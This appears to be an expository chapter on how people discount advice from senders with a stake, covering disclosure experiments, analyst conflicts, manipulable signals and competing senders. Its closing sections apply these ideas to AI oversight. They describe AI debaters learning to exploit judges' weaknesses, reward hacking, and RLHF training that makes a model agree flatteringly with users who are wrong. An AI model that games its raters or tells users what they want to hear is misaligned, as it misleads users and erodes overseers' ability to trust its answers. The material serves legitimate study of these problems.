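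The researchers also varied what the sender wanted. Some senders earned more if the receiver guessed a good rank, so they had reason to hide bad ones. When such a sender says that the receiver came in the top ten, the receiver should conclude that she came tenth. Other senders earned more if the receiver guessed a bad rank. When one of these says that the receiver came third or worse, the receiver should conclude that she came third. The reasoning is the same in both cases, but it leads to bad news about her intelligence in the first and good news in the second.

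Receivers were significantly less sceptical of flattering messages about their intelligence than of equivalent messages about meaningless ranks. They were least sceptical when scepticism implied a particularly poor result. When scepticism implied good news, they were about as sceptical as they were about meaningless ranks, so they could reason about their own test results when they liked the conclusion. Thaler's receivers also favoured welcome conclusions, but their messages were about politics and came from a computer.

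Prior beliefs might explain part of this difference without any wishful thinking. A receiver who expects to have done well, and who isn't sure that the sender is hiding anything, has some reason to doubt that "top ten" means tenth. Receivers with a higher opinion of their performance were less sceptical when scepticism meant bad news and more sceptical when it meant good news. But if confidence were the whole explanation, receivers on average should also have been more sceptical than usual when scepticism favoured them, and they were not. Hagenbach and Saucet suggest that receivers may already have been reasoning as well as they could about the meaningless ranks. If so, the lack of an increase isn't evidence against either explanation.

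In a later version of the paper, Hagenbach and Saucet propose two models of how receivers form their beliefs. In one, a receiver works out the sceptical conclusion and then adjusts her belief towards something more pleasant. In the other, she reasons in steps and stops sooner when she dislikes where they are leading. Receivers' guesses were further from the sceptical conclusion when it threatened their self-image, but either model could explain that pattern. An experimenter could try to tell the models apart by explaining the full chain of reasoning to receivers before they guess. This should help a receiver who would otherwise have stopped partway, but not one who would have reached the sceptical conclusion anyway and then adjusted her belief away from it.

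## Do people discount advice when they know the adviser's stake?

Thaler's receivers hardly responded when senders earned a bonus for being believed, perhaps because they couldn't tell how the bonus would change what senders said. The effect of a commission is easier to predict. If an adviser earns $100 whenever someone takes out a particular credit card, he has an obvious reason to recommend it. People who learn of a stake like this usually become warier, but researchers have found it much harder to establish whether they become warier by the right amount.

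### Reasoning back from a referral bonus

The best evidence that people take an adviser's stake into account comes from Oktar and colleagues (2025), in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*. They model an adviser who cares partly about himself and partly about the listener:

value of a choice to the adviser = λ × (listener's gain) + (1 − λ) × (adviser's gain)

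The weight λ, between 0 and 1, measures the adviser's benevolence. He usually recommends the choice he values most. The listener knows his bonus and has a belief about his benevolence, and she uses Bayes' rule to estimate how good the recommended option is.

In a simplified example, suppose a new credit card is equally likely to be better or worse for the listener than her alternative, so that taking it gives her a gain of 1 or −1. The bonus, if there is one, is worth 1 to the adviser. Assume he recommends the card with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4*V*)), where *V* is the value he puts on her taking it.

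| Adviser | Bonus | Chance that he recommends a better card | Chance that he recommends a worse card | Listener's belief that the recommended card is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger (λ = 0.3) | No | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Stranger (λ = 0.3) | Yes | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Close friend (λ = 0.8) | No | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Close friend (λ = 0.8) | Yes | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

A stranger who recommends a credit card may do so because the card is good or because he wants a bonus for recommending it. Once the listener learns about the bonus, she has less reason to think the card is good. Statisticians call this "explaining away". The bonus matters much less when the adviser is a friend, because a friend would rarely recommend a worse card to get it.

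To test the model, Oktar and colleagues asked 626 American adults to imagine getting advice about a credit card, a house or a medicine. In the credit card version, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and his referral bonus was $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Each participant judged all 16 combinations, rating on a seven-point scale whether the card was a much better choice for them than other cards. They also rated how much each adviser cared about them and how good it would be to get each bonus, and the researchers used these ratings in the model.

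Participants trusted the recommendation less when the bonus was larger, but a bonus reduced their trust less when the adviser seemed to care about them. Across the 16 combinations, average judgements correlated with the model's predictions at 0.96 for credit cards, 0.94 for houses and 0.99 for medicines. The model predicted individual participants' judgements less well, with an average correlation of 0.60.

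A much simpler rule, which subtracts the adviser's incentive from his benevolence, did just as well. It explained 31.9 percent of the variation in individual answers, compared with 31.7 percent for the model, even though the model had three parameters fitted to those answers and the rule had none. The model better predicted how the effect of a bonus shrank as benevolence rose, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

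### When the adviser's gain is also the listener's

A second experiment, with 555 participants, tested the model against the simple rule by linking the two sides' payoffs. In one scenario, the adviser split the referral bonus equally with the person who signed up. In the other two, houses with high commissions also sold at steep discounts, and drug companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients. Participants rated the recommended option more highly when the adviser's reward was larger, although the simple rule predicts that a larger reward will lower trust. The model's correlation with average judgements was 0.96 in all three scenarios, while the rule's correlations were all negative.

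People therefore don't automatically discount advice from everyone who stands to gain. But a higher rating for the card doesn't necessarily mean more trust in the adviser. Someone who signs up under a $1,000 shared bonus gets $500, which is a good reason to like the card even without a recommendation.

The same thing happens in the model. Suppose the payoffs are linked strongly enough that, before any advice, the card has a 75 percent chance of being better when there is a bonus and a 25 percent chance when there isn't. If the adviser is the stranger from the table, the recommendation raises the listener's belief from 25 to 53 percent without the bonus, but only from 75 to 78 percent with it. She ends up more confident in the card when there is a bonus, even though the advice is less informative.

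The experiment also made the link between the payoffs hard to miss. Participants answered a question about it, learned whether they were right and read another explanation, and the researchers excluded 83 people who still hadn't understood. So the result shows what people can do once they understand the link, not how often they work it out for themselves.

Neither experiment can show whether people discount enough because, as in Cai and Wang's game, high correlations don't measure how much people adjust. A listener who adjusted only half as much as the model for every bonus could still correlate perfectly with it. Researchers need real advisers to measure the size of the adjustment, because the advisers in these experiments were imaginary and there is no record of how often they misled anyone.

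### Advice about jars of coins

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment, detailed in Cain's dissertation of the same title, in which 147 students played advisers or receivers. Receivers estimated the value of six jars of coins and earned up to $5 for an accurate estimate. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, while advisers could examine it closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30.

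Some advisers also earned more when the receiver's estimate was accurate, and the receivers knew this. Others earned more when the estimate was too high. For roughly half of these conflicted advisers, the receiver saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion, stating that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimate was.

| Average, in dollars | Shared interests | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
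|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | 15.62 | 16.79 | 16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | 16.48 | 20.16 | 24.16 |
| Receiver's estimate | 14.21 | 16.81 | 18.14 |
| Size of receiver's error | 5.25 | 5.14 | 6.69 |
| Receiver's earnings per round | 1.64 | 1.59 | 1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Conflicted advisers' recommendations exceeded their own private estimates by $3.32 when the receiver didn't know about the conflict, and by $7.10 when she did. Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect receivers to discount what they say, much like the level-2 senders described earlier. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which he calls moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in later experiments.

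This makes the receiver's job harder, because she has to allow for both the adviser's stake and how he reacts to her knowing about it. Suppose she knew that advisers exaggerate by $3.32 when their conflict is secret. If she subtracted that amount after reading a disclosure, her estimate would still be almost $4 above what the adviser thought.

Disclosure raised advisers' average suggestion by $4.00 but receivers' average estimate by only $1.33, so receivers offset about two-thirds of the extra exaggeration. Some of that offset may not reflect distrust, because a receiver who always splits the difference between the suggestion and her own impression will also end up further below a higher suggestion. On the researchers' own measure, the increase in discounting after disclosure was not statistically significant.

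Whether receivers discounted too little depends on the benchmark. The students underestimated the money in the jars, and even advisers with no conflict of interest put it at $15.62 on average, when the true average was $18.16. Receivers who read the disclosure estimated about $2.50 more than those advisers' private estimates, but by luck their average almost exactly matched the true one. Cain acknowledges the problem that inflated advice was often closer to the truth than honest advice would have been.

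The evidence that receivers did worse after disclosure is stronger. Their errors were significantly larger, even when measured against the true values, because some estimates were far too high and others far too low. Learning the true values after each of the last three rounds did not help. Receivers earned slightly less in those rounds than in the first three, though the difference could be due to chance.

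Cain's next experiment, a better test of discounting, paired 261 people to estimate the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each receiver kept the same adviser throughout and had a photograph, a map and a page of facts about each house to rely on besides the advice. Advisers with a conflict had to write out the disclosure by hand. This time, Cain reports, disclosure led to significant discounting, which tended to make estimates more accurate. Receivers in the coin experiment may have understood the warning but had little idea what to believe instead.

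Receivers may also find it hard to ignore a number they have seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment by Cain and Moore, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, some that it came from someone who wanted them to answer too low, and some that it was random. The figure strongly influenced their answers, and what they read about its source made no significant difference. Cain describes the experiment only briefly, so it deserves less weight than the others, but unlike the coin experiment, it kept the advice the same while varying the warning.

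### Experiments in which disclosure helped

Other researchers have found that disclosure improves advice, and Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, discuss three examples. Koch and Schmidt found less biased advice when receivers got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when receivers could punish bad advisers. Sah also found less biased advice in settings with professional norms of putting clients first.

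Cain and Banker argue that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to identify. In Koch and Schmidt's experiment, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, and many gave a figure outside it, which feedback could expose as a lie. Advisers in the coin experiment knew only a broad range, so a suggestion of $24 might have been sincere. Similarly, patients can rarely prove that a doctor recommended a drug for the money.

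Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the distinction is reasonable, and researchers could easily test it by varying how precisely advisers know the truth. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also used coin jars, with advisers who had reputations to protect. They still concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, so reputation alone may not be enough to prevent this.

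This dispute is mostly about how disclosure changes advisers' behavior. If it makes them more careful, receivers should discount their advice less than if they had learned of the conflict some other way, but they should discount it more if disclosure makes advisers exaggerate. The same disclosure may therefore call for opposite adjustments in different settings, and receivers can't tell from its wording which one is right.

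### Following advice that one doesn't trust

A receiver who correctly discounts advice may still follow it. In the dice-lottery experiment described earlier, disclosure lowered trust in bad advice but made people more likely to follow it. When Sah and colleagues repeated the experiment with better prizes, including a $50 voucher in the better lottery, disclosure raised the share of recipients who followed the bad recommendation from 36 percent to 82 percent.

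They then tested whether social pressure was responsible. In one group, the adviser disclosed the conflict himself. In the other, receivers read about it privately in their instructions, without the adviser knowing. The two groups trusted the advice about equally, but 84 percent of the first group followed it, compared with 52 percent of the second. Both groups had the same information, so what they knew about the adviser's stake can't explain the difference. A regulator who wants people to act on their doubts might therefore have someone other than the adviser disclose the conflict.

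*Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) identifies a second kind of pressure. After an adviser discloses a conflict of interest, people worry that turning down the advice will look like an accusation. A patient who would otherwise have said "I'd like to think about it" may now feel that saying so implies her doctor is corrupt.

A known stake can even make people more trusting. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers took a blogger's disclosure of a conflict of interest as a sign of expertise and were more persuaded as a result. The effect was weaker when readers stopped to think about the disclosure. The inference has some basis, since a company may well pay people who know the subject, but it undermines the warning that the disclosure was meant to give.

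### Investors and stock analysts

The over-optimistic stock analysts mentioned earlier often work for banks that want to underwrite new shares (sell them to investors) for the companies the analysts cover. According to figures Cain cites, "buy" recommendations outnumbered "sell" recommendations by about 6 to 1 in the early 1990s and 50 to 1 by the end of the decade. When analysts rarely recommend selling, a "hold" recommendation is bad news about a stock.

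Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, used records of trades on the New York Stock Exchange to see which investors discount analysts' recommendations. In their earlier working paper, large traders, who are mostly institutions, did not trade unusually after a "buy" and sold after a "hold". Small traders, who are mostly individuals, followed the recommendations literally, buying after a "buy" and doing nothing after a "hold". In the published version, large traders do buy after a "strong buy", but they still discount recommendations.

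Analysts whose bank had underwritten a company's shares had a stronger incentive to praise it than other analysts did. Large traders discounted these analysts' positive recommendations more than those of other analysts, but small traders treated both the same. This looks like incentive neglect, and it cost small traders money, as their trades earned less than the normal return.

Trades are still only indirect evidence of beliefs. A small investor may know all about conflicts of interest but not know which bank underwrote which company. She may buy a stock because a recommendation brought it to her attention, not because she fully believed the recommendation. She may do nothing after a "hold" because she doesn't own the stock and has nothing to sell. Large traders may have had their own research and needed no opinion about the analyst. The poor returns show that small investors made a mistake,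 but several mistakes would produce the same losses.

### Pricing an envelope

In *The impact of misinformation on consumer choices*, Knapp and Stelzeneder (2026) came closer to measuring whether receivers who know a sender's stake discount the message by the right amount. Half of the envelopes in their experiment contained $5 and half were empty. Senders with an empty envelope could label it honestly or claim that it contained $5, and they earned $3 if the receiver opened it. Full envelopes always carried an honest label. All receivers knew these rules.

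Of the senders who had to label an empty envelope, 57 percent chose to lie and label it "$5", so an envelope with that label contained $5 with probability 1/(1 + 0.57), or 0.64. Each receiver stated the lowest price at which she would sell such an envelope, then did the same for a lottery ticket that paid $5 with probability 0.64. A receiver who judged the senders correctly should ask the same price for both, whatever her attitude to risk.

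On average, receivers did, asking $3.16 for the envelope and $3.13 for the ticket. Some had learned the true share of liars before pricing the envelope, but the results imply that those who got no help also asked nearly the same for both, about $3.24 and $3.26.

Individual receivers were much less accurate. Among those who got no help, the two prices differed by 77 cents on average. Telling receivers how many senders had lied reduced the gap by 18 cents, giving them a slider that did the Bayesian calculation reduced it by 12 cents, and doing both reduced it by 16 cents. None of these reductions was statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to detect modest improvements reliably.

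Even the good average may overstate how well receivers reasoned. Everyone priced the envelope before the ticket, and about a third gave the same price for both, perhaps to be consistent. A receiver who misjudged the envelope and then repeated her price would appear to have reasoned perfectly. On the other hand, some of the 77 cents is probably noise, because people often give different prices for the same thing when asked twice.

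The experiment also kept the sender's bonus at $3, so it measured how much receivers trusted senders but not how they would respond to a change in the stake. In a pilot with a $5 bonus, 73 percent of senders lied, though the difference from the $3 experiment could be chance. If it is real, the larger bonus should lower a receiver's belief from 0.64 to 0.58 and reduce the expected value of the envelope by about 29 cents. Receivers' prices were already off by 77 cents, so it would be hard to tell whether they had made that adjustment.

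### Why an obvious stake is easier to allow for

The task Oktar and colleagues set explains their participants' success better than the lack of real stakes does. A participant who rates a credit card 3 out of 7 instead of 5 has shown that she knows which way a bonus should move her opinion, but a receiver who has to name a price or estimate a jar of coins must also decide how far to move it. Oktar and colleagues' participants risked no money, because the card was imaginary, and had no real friend to refuse. But Knapp and Stelzeneder's receivers did have money at stake, and their average price was still about right.

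Knowing an adviser's stake helps people see which way the advice is biased, but it helps much less in judging by how much. The note under the coin advice was in large bold type, so receivers could hardly have overlooked it, and they knew that the adviser wanted a high estimate. But they couldn't tell from the note whether he had added $3 or $7.

Small investors had an even harder task, because the analyst's conflict was not printed next to the recommendation and they also had prices, news and other people's opinions to consider. In the credit card study, only the adviser and his bonus changed, and each participant saw every bonus in turn, which made it easy to notice that the bonus should matter. A useful follow-up would test how participants rate the card when each sees only one bonus, as people do when a real adviser recommends something.

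People may also misunderstand how a stake affects advice. Cain and Banker think most people imagine a corrupt adviser who knows what is best for his client but recommends something else. They argue that advisers more often persuade themselves that the profitable option is the best one. In the coin experiment, conflicted advisers' private estimates were more than a dollar higher than those of other advisers, even though they could earn up to $2 extra for getting these right. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that they had persuaded themselves.

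If Cain and Banker are right, the pattern that Oktar and colleagues count as rational could mislead people. In the example above, the close friend's bonus lowers the listener's belief by only 4 points, because he cares about her too much to recommend a card that he knows is worse. But his concern doesn't protect her if the bonus has changed his mind about which card is better. She would then need to discount his advice more than she does in the model, and she is least likely to do so with the people she trusts most.

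## Can competing senders or a different response rule reduce the distortion?

A receiver who discounts a message by the right amount is no longer misled on average, but she doesn't recover the information the sender distorted. With the commission in place, a bicycle buyer who correctly gives a praised bicycle a 0.625 chance of being good still can't tell the 50 good ones from the 30 bad ones. To tell them apart, she needs the seller to lie less, which he will do only if he gains less by lying.

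A receiver can correct a message by discounting it after the sender has chosen it. The receiver can also try to change what the sender gains from distorting the message, either by responding less strongly to it or by making the sender compete with another sender.

### Giving a signal less weight than it deserves

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a receiver who decides in advance how strongly to respond to a signal that senders can inflate. One of their examples is a search engine that ranks websites. Let *t* be a site's true relevance, *x* the signal that the engine measures, and *g* the owner's skill at gaming the ranking. Owners inflate the signal more when the ranking depends on it more:

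*x* = *t* + *w* × *g*

Here *w* is the weight that the engine gives to the signal, so its estimate of *t* is *w* × *x*. Suppose that *t* and *g* are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average squared error is then

(1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴

The first term is the loss from underusing the true information in the signal. The second is the noise from gaming, which grows quickly because a higher weight both encourages gaming and passes more of it on to the ranking.

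Engineers who had only seen honest signals would set *w* to 1. Owners would then start gaming, and the error would rise to 1, which is no better than ignoring the signal. The engineers could collect new data and choose the weight that best fits them, which is 1/(1 + *w*²), where *w* is the weight that owners were responding to. The new weight would be 0.5. Owners would then game less, so the best fit to the next round of data would be 0.8, and to the one after that, 0.61. The weight eventually settles at about 0.68, which is the best fit for the behavior it produces.

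Yet 0.68 is not the best weight to announce. The error is smallest at about 0.59.

| Weight on the signal | Error that the best reading of the signal would leave | Extra error from not using that reading | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 immediately reduces gaming. It barely reduces accuracy, because 0.68 was already the best reading of the signal and small departures from a best choice do little harm. Still, most of the benefit in this example comes from anticipating the gaming at all, which cuts the error from 1 to 0.32. Underweighting the signal cuts the remaining error by only another 9 percent.

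The receiver must also stick to the weight she announced. Once owners have adjusted to a weight of 0.59, the signal is more accurate, and she would do best to raise the weight to 0.74, which would reduce the error to 0.26. If owners expect this switch, they will game the signal more, and she will end up back at 0.68. A dominant search engine may be able to stick to its rule. Frankel and Kartik doubt that one bank among many could, since a bank that underused credit data would lose out to its competitors.

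A receiver could also reach the best weight by accident. Suppose she is slightly cursed, so that her estimate is one-fifth her prior belief and four-fifths the Bayesian estimate. Once senders adjust to her, her weight on the signal is 0.59. She would fail a test against the Bayesian benchmark but make smaller errors than a receiver who passed it. Like the credulous receivers described earlier, she benefits only because senders know how she will respond.

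These results depend on owners differing in how much they game. If they all inflated the signal by the same amount, the engine could subtract that amount to recover the true value. The results also depend on what the receiver wants to know. A college may value the skill that lets some applicants prepare well for an admissions test. In the example, if gaming skill makes up more than about 38 percent of what the receiver wants to measure, she should give the signal more weight than the best reading gives it.

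### Two speakers who both want to look expert

Some senders don't care whether the receiver's estimate is high or low and only want to seem well informed. Economists call their messages reputational cheap talk. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showed in 2006 that these senders tend to pander to what the receiver already believes.

Suppose that it rains on 80 percent of days. Half of all forecasters are skilled and always read the signs correctly, while the other half see signs that are no better than a coin toss. No forecaster knows which kind he is. Listeners see the weather afterwards and think better of a forecaster who was right. If a forecaster's signs point to a dry day, the probability that it will be dry is

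(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.43

When rain is common enough, a forecaster who wants to be right will predict it even if his own evidence points to a dry day. A listener who understands his motives perfectly can only ignore him. If it rained on half of all days, his evidence would be right with probability 0.75, and he would report it truthfully. This fits the experiment by Meloso and colleagues, in which reporters were more truthful when the facts were more uncertain.

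*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) finds that a second speaker can restore honesty if the receiver, a judge, has to choose between the two. In the basic model, exactly one speaker is an expert who knows the state, and the other is a quack who knows nothing about it. The state is a number from −1 to 1, with every value equally likely. Both speakers know who the expert is, but the judge doesn't. The speakers talk at the same time, and each wants only to be picked. The judge must pick one of them and wants to pick the expert. She also has a rough signal of her own, which differs from the state by no more than a certain margin.

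Suppose the margin is 0.5, so the judge can rule out any claim more than 0.5 away from her signal. An honest expert always passes this test. The quack passes half the time if he claims 0, but only a quarter of the time if he claims 1. If the judge tossed a coin whenever both claims passed, the quack would again pander by always claiming 0.

In Hörner and Onuchic's solution, the judge favours the more extreme of two claims that both pass the test. In one version of the rule, she picks the more extreme speaker 83 percent of the time if he claims 1 or −1, and the figure falls towards 50 percent as his claim gets closer to 0. The quack then does equally well whatever he says, so he may as well choose at random from the whole range. The expert has no reason to lie, since a false claim might fail the test. The judge picks the expert 79 percent of the time. This would rise to 95 percent with a margin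 of 0.1 and fall to 67 percent with a margin of 1.

Unlike Frankel and Kartik's search engine, this judge can always act on her best reading of the evidence. When both claims pass, each speaker is equally likely to be the expert, so favouring the extreme claim doesn't lower her chance of picking the expert. But she also has no reason to use exactly the right odds. The game also has an equilibrium in which neither speaker says anything informative and she picks at random.

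The expert stays honest under several changes to the model, but the quack's strategy is more sensitive to them. He goes back to favouring moderate claims if extreme states are rare, or if he starts with the better reputation. For example, suppose the margin is 0.5 and the judge thinks the first speaker is twice as likely as the second to be the expert. If the first speaker is the quack, he never claims anything above 0.5 or below −0.5. The expert also stays honest when imperfectly informed, provided the other speaker has only a noisier version of the expert's information. The proof doesn't cover two speakers with independent evidence.

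The paper's main application is to human raters who compare two chatbots' answers, as in RLHF. The expert is a system with access to the document or tool that the question requires, and the quack lacks that access but can still produce a plausible answer. In this account, all hallucinations (plausible but false answers) come from the quack. Raters who favour the less expected of two equally credible answers remove the quack's reward for sycophancy (saying what the user believes or likes at the expense of accuracy).

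The assumption that exactly one speaker is informed is hard to defend here. Developers often ask raters to compare two answers from the same model, and both may reflect the same gaps in its knowledge. If neither answer has any basis, a rater who follows the rule rewards the bolder guess. The rule also works only if she wants to find the better-informed answer, rather than the one she enjoys reading.

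### How people choose between rival senders

Competition can make messages less accurate without fooling receivers. In an experiment reported in *Communication in context* (Casella, Kartik and colleagues, 2018), a sender promised a receiver a share of $10, and the receiver could accept or decline. If she accepted, the sender could give her any amount, regardless of his promise. If she declined, each got $2. In half of the treatments, two senders made offers and the receiver could pick only one.

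In the laboratory sessions, competition raised the average offer from $4.90 to $5.90. But senders did not pay significantly more, and receivers neither expected significantly more nor became less willing to play. Without competition, $6 offers were rare, and more than half of the time the senders who made them paid nothing. With competition, fewer than a fifth of the senders who offered $6 paid nothing, and the average payment after a $6 offer was about the same as after a $5 offer. Receivers most often expected $5 both after a $5 offer without competition and after a $6 offer with it.

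The receivers in this experiment adjusted well without feedback between rounds. Playing as senders too may have helped them, as it may have helped Cai and Wang's receivers. In an online version, where people played only once and in one role, receivers took offers more literally. After an offer of $6 (scaled up from the smaller online stakes), 44 percent expected the full $6. Online receivers choosing between a $5 and a $6 offer also picked the $6 more than twice as often, so senders gained by inflating their offers.

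Receivers do worse when they have nothing to check the claims against and each sender wants only to be chosen. Anbarci, Feltovich and Gürdal tested this in *What makes communication informative?* with 225 people, mostly students, in Istanbul. Two senders each had a quality between 0 and 50, and both senders knew both numbers. The receiver earned the quality of the sender she picked, while that sender earned 50 and the other earned nothing. Theory predicts that if everyone cares only about money, the receiver will learn nothing from either sender.

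| How senders communicated | Receivers who picked the better sender |
|---|---|
| One number each | 49.6% |
| One written message each | 49.6% |
| Private two-way chat with the receiver | 64.0% |

When senders could send only a number, receivers had little information about which sender was better. The weaker sender overstated his quality by 23 points on average and the stronger one by 7. The true gap between them averaged 20 points under the rules, so exaggeration removed most of it. Written messages contained more truth, but receivers couldn't tell which ones were true. Among senders who named their own quality in writing, 91 percent of the stronger ones told the truth, compared with 7 percent of the weaker ones. But more than 80 percent of both groups claimed to be the better choice.

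Two-way chat let receivers ask questions, and about nine in ten senders then gave precise figures for both qualities. Some of the improvement came from senders' honesty rather than receivers' judgement, because about 10 percent of weaker senders admitted in the chat that they were worse, while none did in writing. If receivers had chosen correctly in those cases and guessed at random in the rest, they would have been right about 55 percent of the time. They did 9 points better than that, so something else must have helped, such as contradictions that their questions exposed. Lying was still easy. When weaker senders gave both figures, about 30 percent of them swapped the two.

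Hörner and Onuchic's judge does better because she knows something about the subject and because only one of her speakers is informed. Even then, people may not recognise the expert. In *Science versus Populism*, a 2023 experiment by Alysandratos and colleagues that Hörner and Onuchic cite, many subjects failed to identify the expert when they compared an expert's advice with a populist's.

How senders are rewarded matters as well as how many there are. In Casella and colleagues' study, senders could win with a single attractive offer, and they inflated it. Thaler's competing senders were judged over the whole study and may have lied little more than unpaid senders.

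### One AI advocate or two

Researchers have proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge chooses between the answers. Researchers usually compare debate with a single advocate, called a consultant, which they assign to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a 2026 paper on how people check a model's claims, summarises early experiments from 2023 and 2024 that favoured debate: judges were more accurate with two opposed advocates than with one assigned advocate. In the 2023 experiment with human judges, many of the errors arose because the single advocate obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent has a reason to point out what the other side leaves out. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that judges in the 2024 work agreed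 more often with stronger single advocates and became less accurate as a result.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) extended this to a subject on which people already had strong views. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. The advocates were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and judges could question them. The counts from 448 sessions with a single advocate show how far judges followed the advocate's argument.

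| What judges heard | Right beforehand | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One advocate, arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| One advocate, arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
| One advocate, all sessions | 61% | 60% |
| Two opposed advocates | 63% | 70% |

Judges moved about as far towards a wrong advocate as towards a right one, even though they could partly tell the difference. Of those who initially disagreed with the advocate, 75 percent changed their minds when it was right and 51 percent when it was wrong. The overall movement was similar because judges were more often right than wrong to begin with, so more of them initially disagreed with a wrong advocate and could be won over.

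Judges with mainstream views gave up a correct answer in 9 percent of sessions with two advocates and 23 percent with one. Sceptical judges improved in both formats, and the difference between the formats could be due to chance. All 896 sessions came from the same 68 people, so the results are less certain than they would be with 896 independent sessions.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by having each person judge only one exchange. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 served as advocates on little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41 to 58 percent, while with a single advocate the share barely changed, from 51 to 49 percent.

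The 16-point improvement probably overstates the advantage of debate, because judges in the debate group started 10 points lower and had more room to improve. Afterwards they were 9 points more accurate than judges who had heard a single advocate. The reported significance tests compare each group with its own earlier answers, not with the other group. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 51 to 58 percent, could easily be due to chance.

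Debate had mixed results when the judges were language models. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though the fall was not quite statistically significant.

A single assigned advocate is also an unusually poor source of advice. Like the seller who praises every bicycle when half of them are bad, it gives the judge no information by the side it takes, so only its arguments can help her. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that this can make the advocate an artificially weak comparison for debate, since it may have to defend an answer it would not endorse. An ordinary chatbot chooses its own answer. If it is right 90 percent of the time on some kind of question, a user who always follows it will be too, and a debate that gave equal time to the wrong answer might only confuse her.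 According to Carro and colleagues' review, debate has consistently beaten letting judges answer by themselves only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues instructed existing models to argue for a side but didn't train them to win. Their experiments therefore test whether an opponent helps the judge correct a message, not whether competition makes the sender more honest. Training would change a model's incentive, and Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of it, with different results. Wells and colleagues used a weaker model as the judge and improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found that training through debate led to less reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) than a standard method that trains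 on an AI system's ratings.

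## Do people who rate or use AI models allow for what the models were rewarded for?

Most people who consult a language model consult only one, so they don't hear from an opponent who can point out what it leaves out, as they would in a debate. The model's training has favoured answers that people like. Whether people allow for this also affects what later models learn to say.

### How approval becomes a reward

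In RLHF, the model's answer is the message, the rater is the receiver, and her rating is the sender's reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A reward model gives every answer a score *r*. Developers fit these scores to raters' choices, modeling the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))). Training then raises the answering model's expected score minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from its earlier behavior.

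At the optimum, training multiplies the odds that the model gives A instead of B by e^((*r*_A − *r*_B)/β). This factor equals the odds that a rater prefers A, raised to the power 1/β, so when β is small, even a slight preference for A among raters greatly raises the odds that the model gives A.

Suppose a user's stated views are right half the time. The model always agrees with her when she is right. When she is wrong, it agrees with probability *q*, which is 20 percent before training. These are the same numbers as in the example of the bicycle seller before his commission, with agreement in place of praise.

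| Raters who prefer the agreeable false answer | *q* after training, β = 1 | *q* after training, β = 0.25 | *q* after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 27% | 56% | 94% |

When β is 0.25 and 60 percent of raters prefer the agreeable answer, the correct belief after the model agrees drops from 0.83 to 0.64. If only 40 percent prefer it, the correct belief rises to 0.96. Raters who allow for the model's incentive can therefore change what the model learns to say, as well as what they believe. In most of the earlier experiments, receivers could not influence what senders said.

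The example assumes that the reward model can detect when the user is wrong. If it can't, it may score agreement highly in general because agreement usually accompanies a good answer. Wang and colleagues call this compression. The reward model reduces many qualities to one score, so a sound argument and a fabricated one may score the same.

### Where the parallel fails

A human sender has to guess what receivers will believe, and he may guess wrong. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia's senders often told the truth because they overestimated how convincing it was. That kind of mistake doesn't protect people who rate AI models, because training reinforces whatever they actually rate well, and the model doesn't have to guess what they will believe.

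The penalty weighted by β can restrain an AI model from lying even if the model doesn't dislike lying. It has a similar effect to the lying costs in Kartik's model, but it applies to any departure from the AI model's earlier behavior, whether its new statements are true or false. If the earlier model was already sycophantic, the penalty helps to preserve the sycophancy.

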